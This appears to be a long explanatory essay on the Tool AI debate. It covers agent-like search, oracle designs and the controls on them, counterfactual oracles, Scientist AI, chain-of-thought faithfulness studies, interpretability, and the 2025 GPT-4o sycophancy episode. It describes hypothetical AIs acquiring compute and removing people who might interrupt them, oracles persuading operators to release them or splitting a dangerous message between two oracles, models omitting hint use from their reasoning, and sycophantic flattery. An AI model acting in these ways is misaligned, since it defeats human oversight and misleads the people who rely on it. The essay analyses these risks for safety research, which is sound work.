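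But when Bird and Layzell examined the circuit, they found no oscillator. The signal was coming from other computers in the room, which gave off faint radio waves as they ran. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the transistors amplified what the tracks picked up. The software had been selecting for a signal, so it favored a circuit that worked as a radio receiver.

The circuit met its criterion perfectly but would have been useless in a room without computers. Testing alone would not have revealed this. The researchers found out only because they looked inside the circuit, and even then it took some detective work. The circuit was harmless and the search had no goals of its own, so the case supports Bostrom's claim about unintended solutions but provides little evidence about how harmful they are likely to be.

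The experiment is also relevant to Karnofsky's premise that a program can score actions without executing them. Bird and Layzell's system scored each circuit by running it on real hardware. A program that only simulated the transistors would not have found the radio unless its model included nearby radio waves. The candidate circuits were interacting with the room before anyone had reviewed them, and that interaction let the search find something its designers had overlooked.

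Bostrom also expected trouble in the search itself. A simple search follows a fixed procedure, but software running a more sophisticated one may have to plan how to search, including which areas to explore, what data to gather and how to use its computers. If it looks for the approach most likely to succeed, it may settle on one that begins with acquiring more computing power and removing anyone who might interrupt it.

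Suppose a program has a week to design a drug. It estimates a 40% chance of success with the computers it has and a 90% chance with ten times as many. If its internal rule is to choose whatever makes success most likely, getting more computers is the better first move. The user asked only for a drug design and expects to review it at the end of the week, but nobody planned to review the steps of the search.

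Every search carries out its own intermediate choices. A route planner running A*, for example, chooses which junction to examine next and examines it without asking the driver. This is harmless because the choice affects only the order in which the program looks at the map. In Bostrom's case, the program must also have a model of the world that includes its own hardware and the people around it, and some way to affect them. Operators can remove many of the obvious ways it could do so by keeping it off the network and fixing its computing budget, although this is a form of boxing.

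Tallinn had complained that he and Karnofsky were hiding their problems in the prediction function. Bostrom described one problem that might be hidden there. A tool that outputs only a drug design could still have acted as an agent while searching for it, and showing the user the finished design gives them no control over that search.

He concluded that if powerful searches may start to behave like agents anyway, building an agent on purpose could be better. Its designers could keep its values separate from its beliefs, so that people could inspect the values and predict something about the outcomes it would bring about. People could not do this if the behaviour emerged from a search by accident, because there would be no separate set of values to inspect.

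The comparison favours the agent only if someone can build it with the readable design Bostrom had in mind, in which values and beliefs are written into separate parts. AI companies have not used that design. Their systems in 2026 are mostly large neural networks, whose developers do not write in values and beliefs separately, whether or not the systems acquire goals in training. Bostrom's argument is a good reason not to assume that a tool is predictable, but a weaker reason to prefer the agents that people know how to make.

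### The restatement of 2021

In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky argued that the planner would need many of the same parts as an agent, and that these parts would be hard to get right. People often sum up his side of the debate more strongly, saying that the danger lies in the plan itself, whoever carries it out. That wording dates from September 2021, when Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. They held the debate in writing on Discord, with Nate Soares of MIRI as moderator.

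On 8 September, Yudkowsky said that when the search is strong enough, "it is the search itself that is dangerous", rather than the details of the planning process. Four days later, Soares set out the argument as he understood it and wrote that "the scariness is a property of the plan itself". The best-known version of the argument is therefore Soares's paraphrase. Yudkowsky also asked readers not to present any single point from the conversation as his main idea, since he had been answering whatever the other person doubted.

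Soares's reasoning starts from plans that work. If a plan for founding a company would make its owner rich almost every time, whatever competitors did and whatever went wrong, it must contain instructions for noticing obstacles and getting around them. It might also include very good methods for working out what rivals are thinking and putting pressure on their weak points. The plan would have those features no matter who or what wrote it. A plan that can overcome obstacles on the way to one target could do the same on the way to another, so its effectiveness doesn't ensure that its target is good.

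This also explains why Soares thought it would be difficult to keep such a plan under human control. People want it to overcome every obstacle except their own attempts to stop it or change its aim. But to a plan that corrects for disturbances, an attempt to switch it off is another disturbance.

Ngo returned to the question Karnofsky had raised nine years earlier, asking about a system that receives a description of a situation and a goal, writes a plan and leaves it for people to read. Yudkowsky accepted that the idea was coherent and that such a system might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. But he pointed out that anyone could give it a description of the real world as the situation. In a comment of 25 September on a later write-up by Ngo, he added that such a planner becomes an agent by "adding an external switch that routes its outputs to a motor".

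The switch is a fair description of the engineering. A planner and an agent can be almost the same machine, so it is dangerous to leave a planner where someone could turn it into an agent. But this does not show that the planner does harm while the switch is off. Turning the switch on is a small step, but it matters a good deal to anyone the agent could harm.

Yudkowsky's best answer to this was an example in which a superintelligence designs nanomachines and outputs a DNA sequence. The superintelligence could send the sequence directly to a laboratory that makes proteins, or a person could read it on a screen and retype it into an email to the same laboratory. Yudkowsky saw no obvious difference in safety between the two.

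Having a person carry out the plan adds safety only through that person's judgement. Someone who can tell what a long string of letters will build is a real safeguard, but someone who can't only delays the plan. Yudkowsky's example works because he chose an output that nobody can read, so it doesn't show how many useful outputs are like that.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a later essay, attributes the problem to "the actual raw difficulty of the search". On this view, making an AI follow instructions is only part of the task. Harder goals require more powerful plans, and nobody knows how to specify a search that finds very powerful plans but excludes catastrophic ones.

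Chess programs search well enough to beat grandmasters, but they have never endangered anyone, because they model only a board and 32 pieces and the plans they consider are sequences of moves. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies only to a search that is strong and also covers the real world.

### When a printed plan can do harm

A printed plan can harm a well-meaning user only if it contains a harmful step, the reviewer misses it, and someone then carries it out. With an agent, a harmful step in the plan is enough. This makes a tool safer, but how much safer depends on how good the review is.

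Suppose a company asks for 200 plans a year, and 4 of them contain a step that would cause serious damage. An agent would carry out all 4. If the company uses a tool instead and its reviewers catch 3, the damage falls by three quarters, which Karnofsky could cite in favor of tools. If the plans later become so intricate that the reviewers catch only 1 in 4, the tool still does better than the agent, but 3 harmful plans go ahead. And if a single harmful plan could cause an irreversible disaster, the company is not safe even when its reviewers miss only one, as Yudkowsky could point out.

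In the factory example, the review is easy because Plan B is to hand the plant over to the software, and any owner can understand that and say no. This is a good reply to Armstrong as long as the plan comes in that form. He expected real plans to be lists of small actions, such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician or typing a certain series of commands, and nobody could see from the list where it was leading. A reader would have to rely on the report step to find out.

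Commenters under his 2012 post replied that he had assumed an unreadable machine. One said that many AI systems stored their knowledge in a form people could read, so programmers could follow and correct their planning, and simpler AIs could monitor more complex ones if necessary. Another answered that all but a few of the most basic techniques were already hard to read, even in a spam filter. The second commenter proved closer to right, because the neural networks behind today's AI agents are much harder to read than the systems either of them had in mind.

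An owner who understands plan B may still accept it, because rejecting it means giving up 19 points of extra output. If a rival has accepted a similar plan, the owner may not be able to afford to refuse. The tool leaves the choice to the owner, who faces the same commercial pressure as everyone else.

Yudkowsky made a concession for outputs that are much easier to check than to produce. In 2021 he told Ngo that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem were enough to save the world, he would drop everything else and work on that, because building an AI to find such a proof looked a lot easier than the alternatives. A person or a simple program can check a proof line by line without trusting the machine that found it or knowing how it searched. In his comments on Ngo's write-up, Yudkowsky said he was fine with something proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, before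 the world ended.

A proof also changes nothing in the world except what mathematicians know. Yudkowsky thought science would be harder because people have to understand and judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it often has to design experiments, which means planning actions for their effects.

Protein folding falls between the two. In 2012 Yudkowsky used it as an example of an answer that people would have to take on trust, because nobody can verify a protein's shape by looking at its sequence. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later learned to predict those shapes without general intelligence or any apparent goals beyond that task. Biologists cannot follow how it reaches a prediction, but they can compare the prediction with a structure measured in the laboratory. An experiment can therefore make up for some of what a reviewer doesn't understand, provided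 that a small-scale trial is safe and resembles the conditions of use. Bird and Layzell's radio would not have met the second condition.

Ngo asked what separated protein folding from designing nanotechnology, a question Yudkowsky thought might be close to the root of their disagreement. Yudkowsky said that if the two tasks were of the same kind, people might be able to design nanotechnology safely with a successor to AlphaFold. He did not believe they were, and he expected any AI that could design nanotechnology to have abilities that carried over to understanding and manipulating people. Ngo expected AI to become better than humans at theorem-proving, programming and many kinds of science while remaining far from that level of generality. On Ngo's view, people would have years of useful plans they could read or test before they met one they could neither read nor test.

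## Whether a machine can explain its plan without steering the reader

A human reviewer is a safeguard only if she understands the plan. Karnofsky's tool therefore depends on its report step, which turns the chosen plan into something a person can read and judge. In his pseudocode, this step was a single line that opened a display like Google Maps. Yudkowsky thought this made a serious problem look simple. A program can always print what it has computed, but people may not be able to use the printout. If the program searches for wording they can use, it has to predict how that wording will affect them.

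### Why printing the plan may not be enough

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky imagined asking the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move. The full answer is a search tree of billions of move sequences, each ending in a position that a formula has scored. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each player, already gives 35⁶ sequences, or about 1.8 billion. A club player could follow any one of these sequences, but reading them all at one per second would take 58 years.

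A short explanation can fail too. In Yudkowsky's protein example, the explanation is simply that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, but the reader still has to trust the prediction of how the protein will fold or send the sequence to a laboratory.

A chess program can shorten its answer by a fixed rule, such as showing the line it expects if both sides play well and the strongest reply to each obvious alternative. This works because only the result matters in chess. A plan to treat a disease or reorganise a city's traffic affects thousands of things, and it is much harder to write a rule in advance that picks out the ones a reader needs to know about.

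Yudkowsky expected users to get tired of taking answers on faith and to add a requirement to the scoring rule that the plan be understandable. Whether a plan is understandable depends on the reader, so to score an explanation, the program must predict what the reader will believe after seeing it. It will then select explanations that produce whatever reaction the rule rewards, which makes the reader's state of mind part of what it optimises.

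### The patient who wants a cheap cure

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an example he simplified from a comment by the LessWrong user Viliam_Bur. A patient asks how to get rid of his disease most cheaply. The program answers that he can't, that he will die soon whatever he does, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The program has predicted that he will kill himself when he reads the report. Once he does, the disease is gone, the cure has cost nothing, and the report has proved accurate.

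The forecast is self-fulfilling because it comes true only if the patient reads it. Yudkowsky used it to show what can happen when a program is scored on how accurate the reader's beliefs turn out to be. If the program is scored on the outcome instead, he wrote, it might say something false that leads the patient to do the right thing. If it is scored on the patient's happiness, the scoring would favor talking him into taking drugs.

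Invented numbers show how these rules can pull apart. Suppose a patient has a disease with one unpleasant treatment, and the program can send any of four messages:

- **Honest:** the treatment is hard to bear, and about 60% of people in your position recover.
- **Falsely reassuring:** the treatment nearly always works. More patients finish the course if they believe this, so 70% recover.
- **Bleak:** you will die whatever you do. The patient refuses treatment, and his chance of recovery falls to 1%.
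- **Flattering:** you know your own body better than any doctor, and your plan to rest at home is a good one. He mostly skips the treatment and has a 20% chance.

| Message | Recovery chance the patient expects | Health outcome (actual chance, %) | Belief accuracy | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 60 | 76 | 60 |
| Falsely reassuring | 95% | **70** | 73 | 80 |
| Bleak | 1% | 1 | **99** | 5 |
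| Flattering | 90% | 20 | 35 | **95** |

Approval is the rating out of 100 that the patient gives right after reading. Belief accuracy uses a standard method for scoring forecasts. If the patient expects to recover with probability *b*, and his real chance is *p*, the score is:

*100 × (1 − [p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b²])*

For the honest message, the part in square brackets is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24, which gives a score of 76. Forecasters like this method because it normally rewards honesty, since the true belief scores highest for any fixed chance of recovery. The bleak message avoids this constraint by lowering the chance itself, because a patient who is almost certain to die is easier to forecast than one who may recover.

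Each rule picks a different message, and none picks the honest one. No weighted mix of the rules picks it here either. The honest message beats the reassuring one only if accuracy counts more than 3.3 times as much as health, and it beats the bleak one only if accuracy counts less than 2.6 times as much. Giving approval some weight moves these two limits further apart. With other numbers a mix might work, but the designer would have to know how patients react to choose the weights.

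The program does choose the honest message if it ignores the patient's reaction and reports its own estimates of 60% with the treatment and 1% without. Karnofsky's original report worked in roughly this way, since it displayed predictions under different assumptions and did not score what the reader did next. The disease example is therefore a good argument against scoring explanations by their effects, but Karnofsky had not proposed that. Yudkowsky still had to show that a program would need to score explanations this way.

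### Printing AIXI's policy

They discussed this in their comment exchange about AIXI, Hutter's formal agent. AIXI weights every computer program that could have produced its observations so far by 2^(−ℓ), where *ℓ* is the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts four times as much as a 12-bit one. It then chooses the actions with the highest weighted average reward across these programs. Nobody can run AIXI exactly, because it would need unlimited computing power, but its definition is precise enough to argue about.

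Karnofsky had proposed printing AIXI's best policy with a fixed formatter and answering questions about the policy's effects with another fixed routine. Yudkowsky questioned what there would be to print. The programs inside AIXI need not contain anything that corresponds to a patient or a house. One might represent the world as atoms, another as quantum fields and another as "giant moving paperclips". They need only share the same final step, which is to predict the next piece of sensory data. AIXI's plans are also just a series of output signals.

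A fixed formatter could print those signals accurately, but the reader would not understand them. Yudkowsky allowed that someone might one day build a planner whose thoughts such a formatter could translate without reasoning about what humans understand, but he expected this to be hard.

His objection to the question about effects would apply even to a readable machine. He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If a program has no information that music matters to people, nothing would lead it to report that difference. The same program might propose a plan to free up a large amount of computer storage without reporting that the plan overwrites everyone's music.

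One could tell the machine to report every change to a file, but it would then have to decide whether changes to its own internal files count. If it reported every consequence, the report would be too long to read. In practice, a plan's "effects" are the ones someone cares about, so even an honest summary requires some knowledge of human values.

This is a better argument than the disease example, because it applies even to a program that isn't designed to influence the reader's reaction. But the program may need only a rough idea of what people care about, especially if the reader can ask follow-up questions. Language models have since learned from ordinary text that people are attached to their music, so this part of the problem has turned out easier than it looked in 2012, though a model may still leave such a fact out of its explanation.

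### Google Maps and the Netflix Prize

Karnofsky answered that he wasn't recommending AIXI as a design, and that software makers had repeatedly solved problems of this kind. His example was Google Maps, which uses limited inputs and works differently from how he thinks. He couldn't understand a dump of its calculations, but it makes good predictions about real roads, and the displayed route shows him what it predicts and roughly why.

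Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is nowhere near as complex as the human brain. He pointed instead to the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to work out why it recommended a particular film. He planned to keep some parts of an AI understandable to its programmers, but he expected this to be perhaps 30% of the total difficulty, and possibly the point where the whole plan failed, "because it doesn't happen naturally".

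Karnofsky had the opposite intuition. He supposed that the people who built the Netflix entry had good interfaces for seeing why it recommended what it did, and that they had used them to improve it. He said he might look into it, but not as a high priority. Neither man offered evidence about how the team had worked.

Even if Karnofsky was right about the interfaces, the contest is a poor guide to his proposal. The organisers compared each entry's predictions with viewers' actual ratings, so a team could add a 107th algorithm, see the error fall and keep it without knowing why it helped. That method depends on having good measurements, but Karnofsky wanted people to judge AIXI's policy before anyone carried it out, when there would be no results to measure.

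### The flattering version of ChatGPT

Developers now train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which brings them close to the approval column of the table. This went wrong on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that its answers were geared to the user's approval at the expense of quality. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

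The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have combined to make the model more sycophantic.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline tests missed the problem and that some testers said the model seemed slightly off, but the company went ahead because the results of A/B tests were good. In those tests, a small group of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, their preferences and how much they used it. A model that has learned to win thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on such a test because the test counts those ratings.

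Nobody had told the model to manipulate anyone, so the episode supports Yudkowsky's claim that an innocent-sounding criterion can reward steering the reader. The flattery was also easy to catch, because people notice when it is excessive. The doctor who falsely reassures her patients would be harder to detect, because few of her patients would complain and they do better than patients who hear the truth.

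OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should make flattery less rewarding, but it may do less to improve honesty. In the example, it would shift the choice from the flattering message towards the reassuring one, since patients who recover are likely to be satisfied later.

### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

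Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can serve as the report Karnofsky wanted only if it reveals what led to the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether it does, using 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and a third to unauthorised access to the answer key.

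If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The analysis left out a sixth hint, which only reordered the options. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best and was not strongly related to model size.

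Models acknowledged some types of hint much more often than others: the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. A reviewer would therefore have had more success looking for signs of rule-breaking than for signs of undue deference.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. When Young used keyword rules and a panel of three other models as judges, the overall rate on the same cases rose to 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% under the main method but 39% in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which used less explicit hints. Still, Seed-1.6-Flash left out the hint more than 60% of the time under both of Young's methods.

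A companion study, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user sees. It looked at 10,506 cases in which a model had given the hinted wrong answer:

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case. Its reasoning mentioned the hint 93% of the time, but none of its 819 final answers did.

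The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Young searched for keywords such as "expert" and "evaluation", which are more likely to turn up by chance in thousands of words of reasoning than in a short answer. The models were also asked only to select one option, so a bare answer would count as an omission even if the model concealed nothing.

With those reservations, the result gives Karnofsky's fixed formatter some support. A program that simply displayed the reasoning would have shown the reader a mention of the hint in about 88% of cases, compared with about 33% for the answer alone. But Karnofsky had assumed that the formatter would receive a true record of the calculation. The reasoning is text that the model has learned to produce, and training can make it less informative. Young cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for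 reward, the models mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

### Reading the network itself

Interpretability researchers try to get that record from inside the network. At the end of 2025 the prospects looked mixed. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recalled a neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to social emotions. Méloux and colleagues pointed out that several popular interpretability methods have a similar flaw, because they can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

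The same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately practical problems.

The news in late 2026 was much better. A neural network consists largely of neurons, small units that each output a number depending on their input. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argued that it is mostly wrong to think of neurons as mixing unrelated concepts. Most researchers had held that view for years, citing a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

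Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, started a project at OpenAI in 2023 that could explain only about 1.7% of neurons. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the exact figures depend on what counts as one job.

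The essay also bears on Yudkowsky's remark that understandability doesn't happen naturally. Cammarata had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model. Engineers later changed the design of such networks to help their deep layers learn, not to make them easier to interpret. With those changes and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

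Two papers with supporting results followed in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations studied in a Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

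The practical benefits are more modest so far. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the task, though they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on the leading companies' unpublished designs.

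Neurons could each be readable and still be too numerous for anyone to read them all, like the items in Deep Blue's tree. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A 1,000-token plan from the largest model would therefore involve about 286 million neuron activations.

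In 2012 Yudkowsky described a similar difficulty with the memory allocations inside an operating system. People can understand them, but they happen so fast that seeing only the significant ones would take an algorithm to pick them out. An algorithm that did the same for neurons would have to leave things out, just as the report step does. But researchers can now test explanations of neurons without asking whether a reader likes them. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, then had another model use the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. That model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

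Predictive accuracy is a much better target than approval, because flattery doesn't help anyone predict a neuron's behaviour. But an accurate description can still miss things that matter. One of the neurons studied is mainly about Colorado and has a rare second role involving tornadoes. A description that left out the tornadoes would predict nearly all of the neuron's behaviour correctly. The one harmful step that a reviewer is looking for in a long plan would be about as rare.

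## Oracles: systems that only answer questions

### Three things called an oracle

Suppose a financial regulator asks an AI how likely a certain bank is to fail this year. An oracle does nothing but answer questions, but that leaves open how it arrives at the answer. People in the Tool AI debate used the word for three different systems:

| System | What determines its answer | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
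| An agent in a box | Its own goal, whatever that is | It gives whatever answer might get it released |
| An agent whose goal is to answer correctly | Which answer will turn out to be accurate | It makes its answers come true |
| A predictor with no goal | A calculation from its data | It is mistaken, or people react badly to a correct answer |

Karnofsky first used "oracle" for his own goalless predictor, but in his critique he treated the boxed agent as the usual meaning and the agent that "wishes" to answer well as an alternative. A LessWrong commenter objected that he had this backwards, citing a 2007 email by Yudkowsky, among other sources, as evidence that "oracle" normally meant an AI with the goal of answering questions. Another commenter replied that it hardly mattered which meaning was more popular, because Karnofsky was trying to describe a system that fitted neither.

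That reply was right about Karnofsky, but it didn't settle whether such a system could exist. *Superintelligence 15*, a LessWrong reading guide to Bostrom's book, quotes an old response in which Yudkowsky argued that even a question-answering AI needs goals to decide how to think. On that view, no system fits the last row of the table, and anyone who proposes a goalless oracle is proposing one of the agents. Yudkowsky thought warnings about agents applied to any design that would work, although Karnofsky thought his was exempt.

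According to the guide, Bostrom's definition of an oracle covers both a tool that does not behave like an agent and a rational agent that can act only by answering questions. He also counted pocket calculators as oracles that are superhuman in a very narrow field.

### Controlling an oracle that may have bad goals

*Thinking Inside the Box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012), was the main early paper on controlling oracles and appeared in the same year as Karnofsky's critique. It assumes that an AI could become far more intelligent than any human and that its goals might be flawed. The oracle it describes runs on a computer in one place and learns about the world from a read-only store of data. Its operators exchange text messages with it and can reset it between questions.

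"Thinking Inside the Box: Controlling and Using an Oracle AI" (2012) discusses physical controls, such as keeping the computer off the network, and ways to limit what the oracle knows, such as wiping its memory or running it inside a simulated world. The paper also discusses ways to shape the oracle's goals, such as making it care only about a short period or be indifferent to certain events.

Each method has a weakness. A sealed room doesn't stop an oracle from persuading the people who read its messages. An oracle that knows little about people will be worse at manipulating them, but also worse at answering questions about an economy or an epidemic. Wiping its memory disrupts plans that depend on several conversations, but the operators may have to explain each problem again. Giving it a safe goal would be the best protection, but nobody knows how to do that reliably.

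Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recommended physical controls in every case but thought these were not enough, and found serious problems with the other methods. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI that is free to act, but could still be dangerous. Their paper starts from an agent that needs to be confined, which partly supports Karnofsky's complaint, but much of it is about giving that agent a better goal, which supports the commenter who corrected him.

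In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that people might be able to use an oracle they don't trust if its answers, like mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to find. For answers that people can't easily check, he suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only if all the oracles agree. Oracles with different goals would be unlikely to tell the same lie, but oracles that shared a goal might have the same reason to lie. They might also make the same mistake if they learned from the same data.

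Bostrom also warned that the operator might misuse an oracle that works as intended. If someone asks how to seize control of a government, an honest oracle is more dangerous than a dishonest one. Karnofsky accepted the same limit for tool AI.

### A forecast that brings down a bank

Checking the answer afterwards or comparing several oracles doesn't help if the answer comes true because people believe it. Suppose the oracle publishes its forecast for the bank, and depositors withdraw their money if the figure is high. Let *p* be the announced chance of failure and *0.1 + 0.8p* the true chance. The bank then has a 10% chance of failing if the oracle announces 0 or publishes nothing, and a 90% chance if it announces 1.

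The scoring method from the patient example, which is based on squared error, gives an expected error of:

*(0.1 + 0.8p)(1 − p)² + (0.9 − 0.8p)p² = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p²*

| Announced chance | True chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

An oracle that tries to minimise its error will announce either 0 or 1. The two forecasts score equally well, so the oracle has no reason to prefer the one under which the bank survives. The only forecast that matches the true chance is 0.5, but it scores worst, because an event with even odds is the hardest to predict.

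For this to happen, the oracle only needs to account for the effect of its announcement when it chooses the answer with the lowest expected error, even if it doesn't dislike banks or want power. An oracle that aimed for accuracy over many years would have another reason to interfere, since it could make the whole world easier to predict.

A predictor with no goal would not choose between 0 and 1 in this way, but its designers would still have to decide which question it should answer. It could accurately report 0.1, the chance of failure if nobody hears the forecast, or 0.5, the chance of failure if everybody hears a forecast of 0.5.

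### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove the incentive. They deliberately assumed the worst about the oracle. It is arbitrarily intelligent, it tries to maximise its reward, and at least one of the messages it could send would persuade people to release it. They called their design the counterfactual oracle, and it works as follows:

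1. The oracle writes its answer.
2. A random process decides whether to erase the answer, which it does only rarely.
3. If it doesn't erase the answer, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote.
4. If it does erase the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits to see what happens, compares the outcome with the stored answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

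In symbols, the reward is *R = I × S(F, o)*, where *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is the quantity it was asked about, and *S* is a scoring rule whose expected score is highest when the answer is the true average of *F*. The indicator *I* is 1 if the system erases the answer and 0 otherwise.

When nobody reads the bank forecast, the chance of failure is 0.1 regardless of what the oracle wrote. Its expected squared error is *0.1(1 − o)² + 0.9o²*, which is smallest at *o* = 0.1, where it equals 0.09. Announcing 1 would give an error of 0.9. Frightening the depositors no longer improves the score, because they see the answer only when the oracle receives no reward. For the same reason, a message that persuaded someone to release the oracle would not improve its score.

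The erasure also matters for the choice of scoring rule. One rule that Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss gives a score of *2oF − o²*, where *o* is the oracle's answer and *F* is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. This differs from the negative squared error only by *F²*, which the oracle cannot affect if nobody reads its answer. If people do read it, announcing 0 scores 0 and announcing 1 scores 0.8 on average, so the rule rewards the oracle for bringing the bank down. Two rules that are equivalent for an unread forecast can therefore reward very different behaviour once people react to it.

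They tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people did see it, a company earned 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if the network forecast 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the company earned 7.8.

The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not, because a forecast that would be correct if nobody read it is always too low once investors have seen it. For the company that would have earned 6 if nobody had read the forecast, the network would have had to publish a forecast of 10.5 to be correct. The bank has the same problem, since publishing the counterfactual forecast of 0.1 raises the true chance to 0.18. The design removes the reward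 for manipulation, but its published forecasts can still affect events, and they predict what would happen if nobody read them.

The design also limits people to questions whose answers a machine can score without anyone having read them. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment even after the system has erased the answer, or there will be nothing to score the answer against. The regulator also cannot respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle about the same bank, because the first might anticipate this and predict what would happen after people read the second one's forecast.

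These limits mostly rule out the use Karnofsky had in mind. He wanted a machine to propose plans, but if nobody reads a new plan, nobody carries it out and there is no result to score. People could ask the oracle to forecast the results of a plan they had already decided to carry out, but they would have to come up with it themselves.

Learning is slow as well. If the system erases one answer in 100, it takes about 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 scored answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses to plan. People can then read every answer, but the method depends on how well that model represents a world without the oracle's forecasts.

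Armstrong and O'Rourke also described a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. This design suits questions that are hard to score in secret. For example, the oracle could pick one research project from a list. The operators would fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

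A short list of allowed answers makes it much harder for an oracle to persuade its operators to release it, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. If the regulator allows only "yes" or "no", the oracle has a 90% chance of being right about the bank either way, and one word is enough to start a run. The short list also fails if several oracles share the job. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to 5 bits, so they ask two oracles for half each of a 10-bit answer. If they can't check the first half before they see the second, each oracle can contribute half of a dangerous message.

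### Scientist AI

Armstrong and O'Rourke accepted that the oracle might be an agent and tried to make its goal harmless. The best-developed attempt to build a predictor with no goal is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the design and compares it to earlier work on oracles.

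The Scientist AI proposal is based on the claim that, to escape human control, an AI needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Scientist AI is meant to have the intelligence without the goals, and its only action is to report a probability. It consists of a world model, which proposes theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X*. The system keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer.

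The world model gives each theory a weight that depends on how simple it is and how well it explains the data. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight. The inference machine then averages the theories' predictions by weight. If two theories have equal weight, and the bank's chance of failure is 40% under one and 2% under the other, the machine reports 21%. Ordinary training may settle on either theory alone, and a system that settled on the second would be far too confident that the bank was safe.

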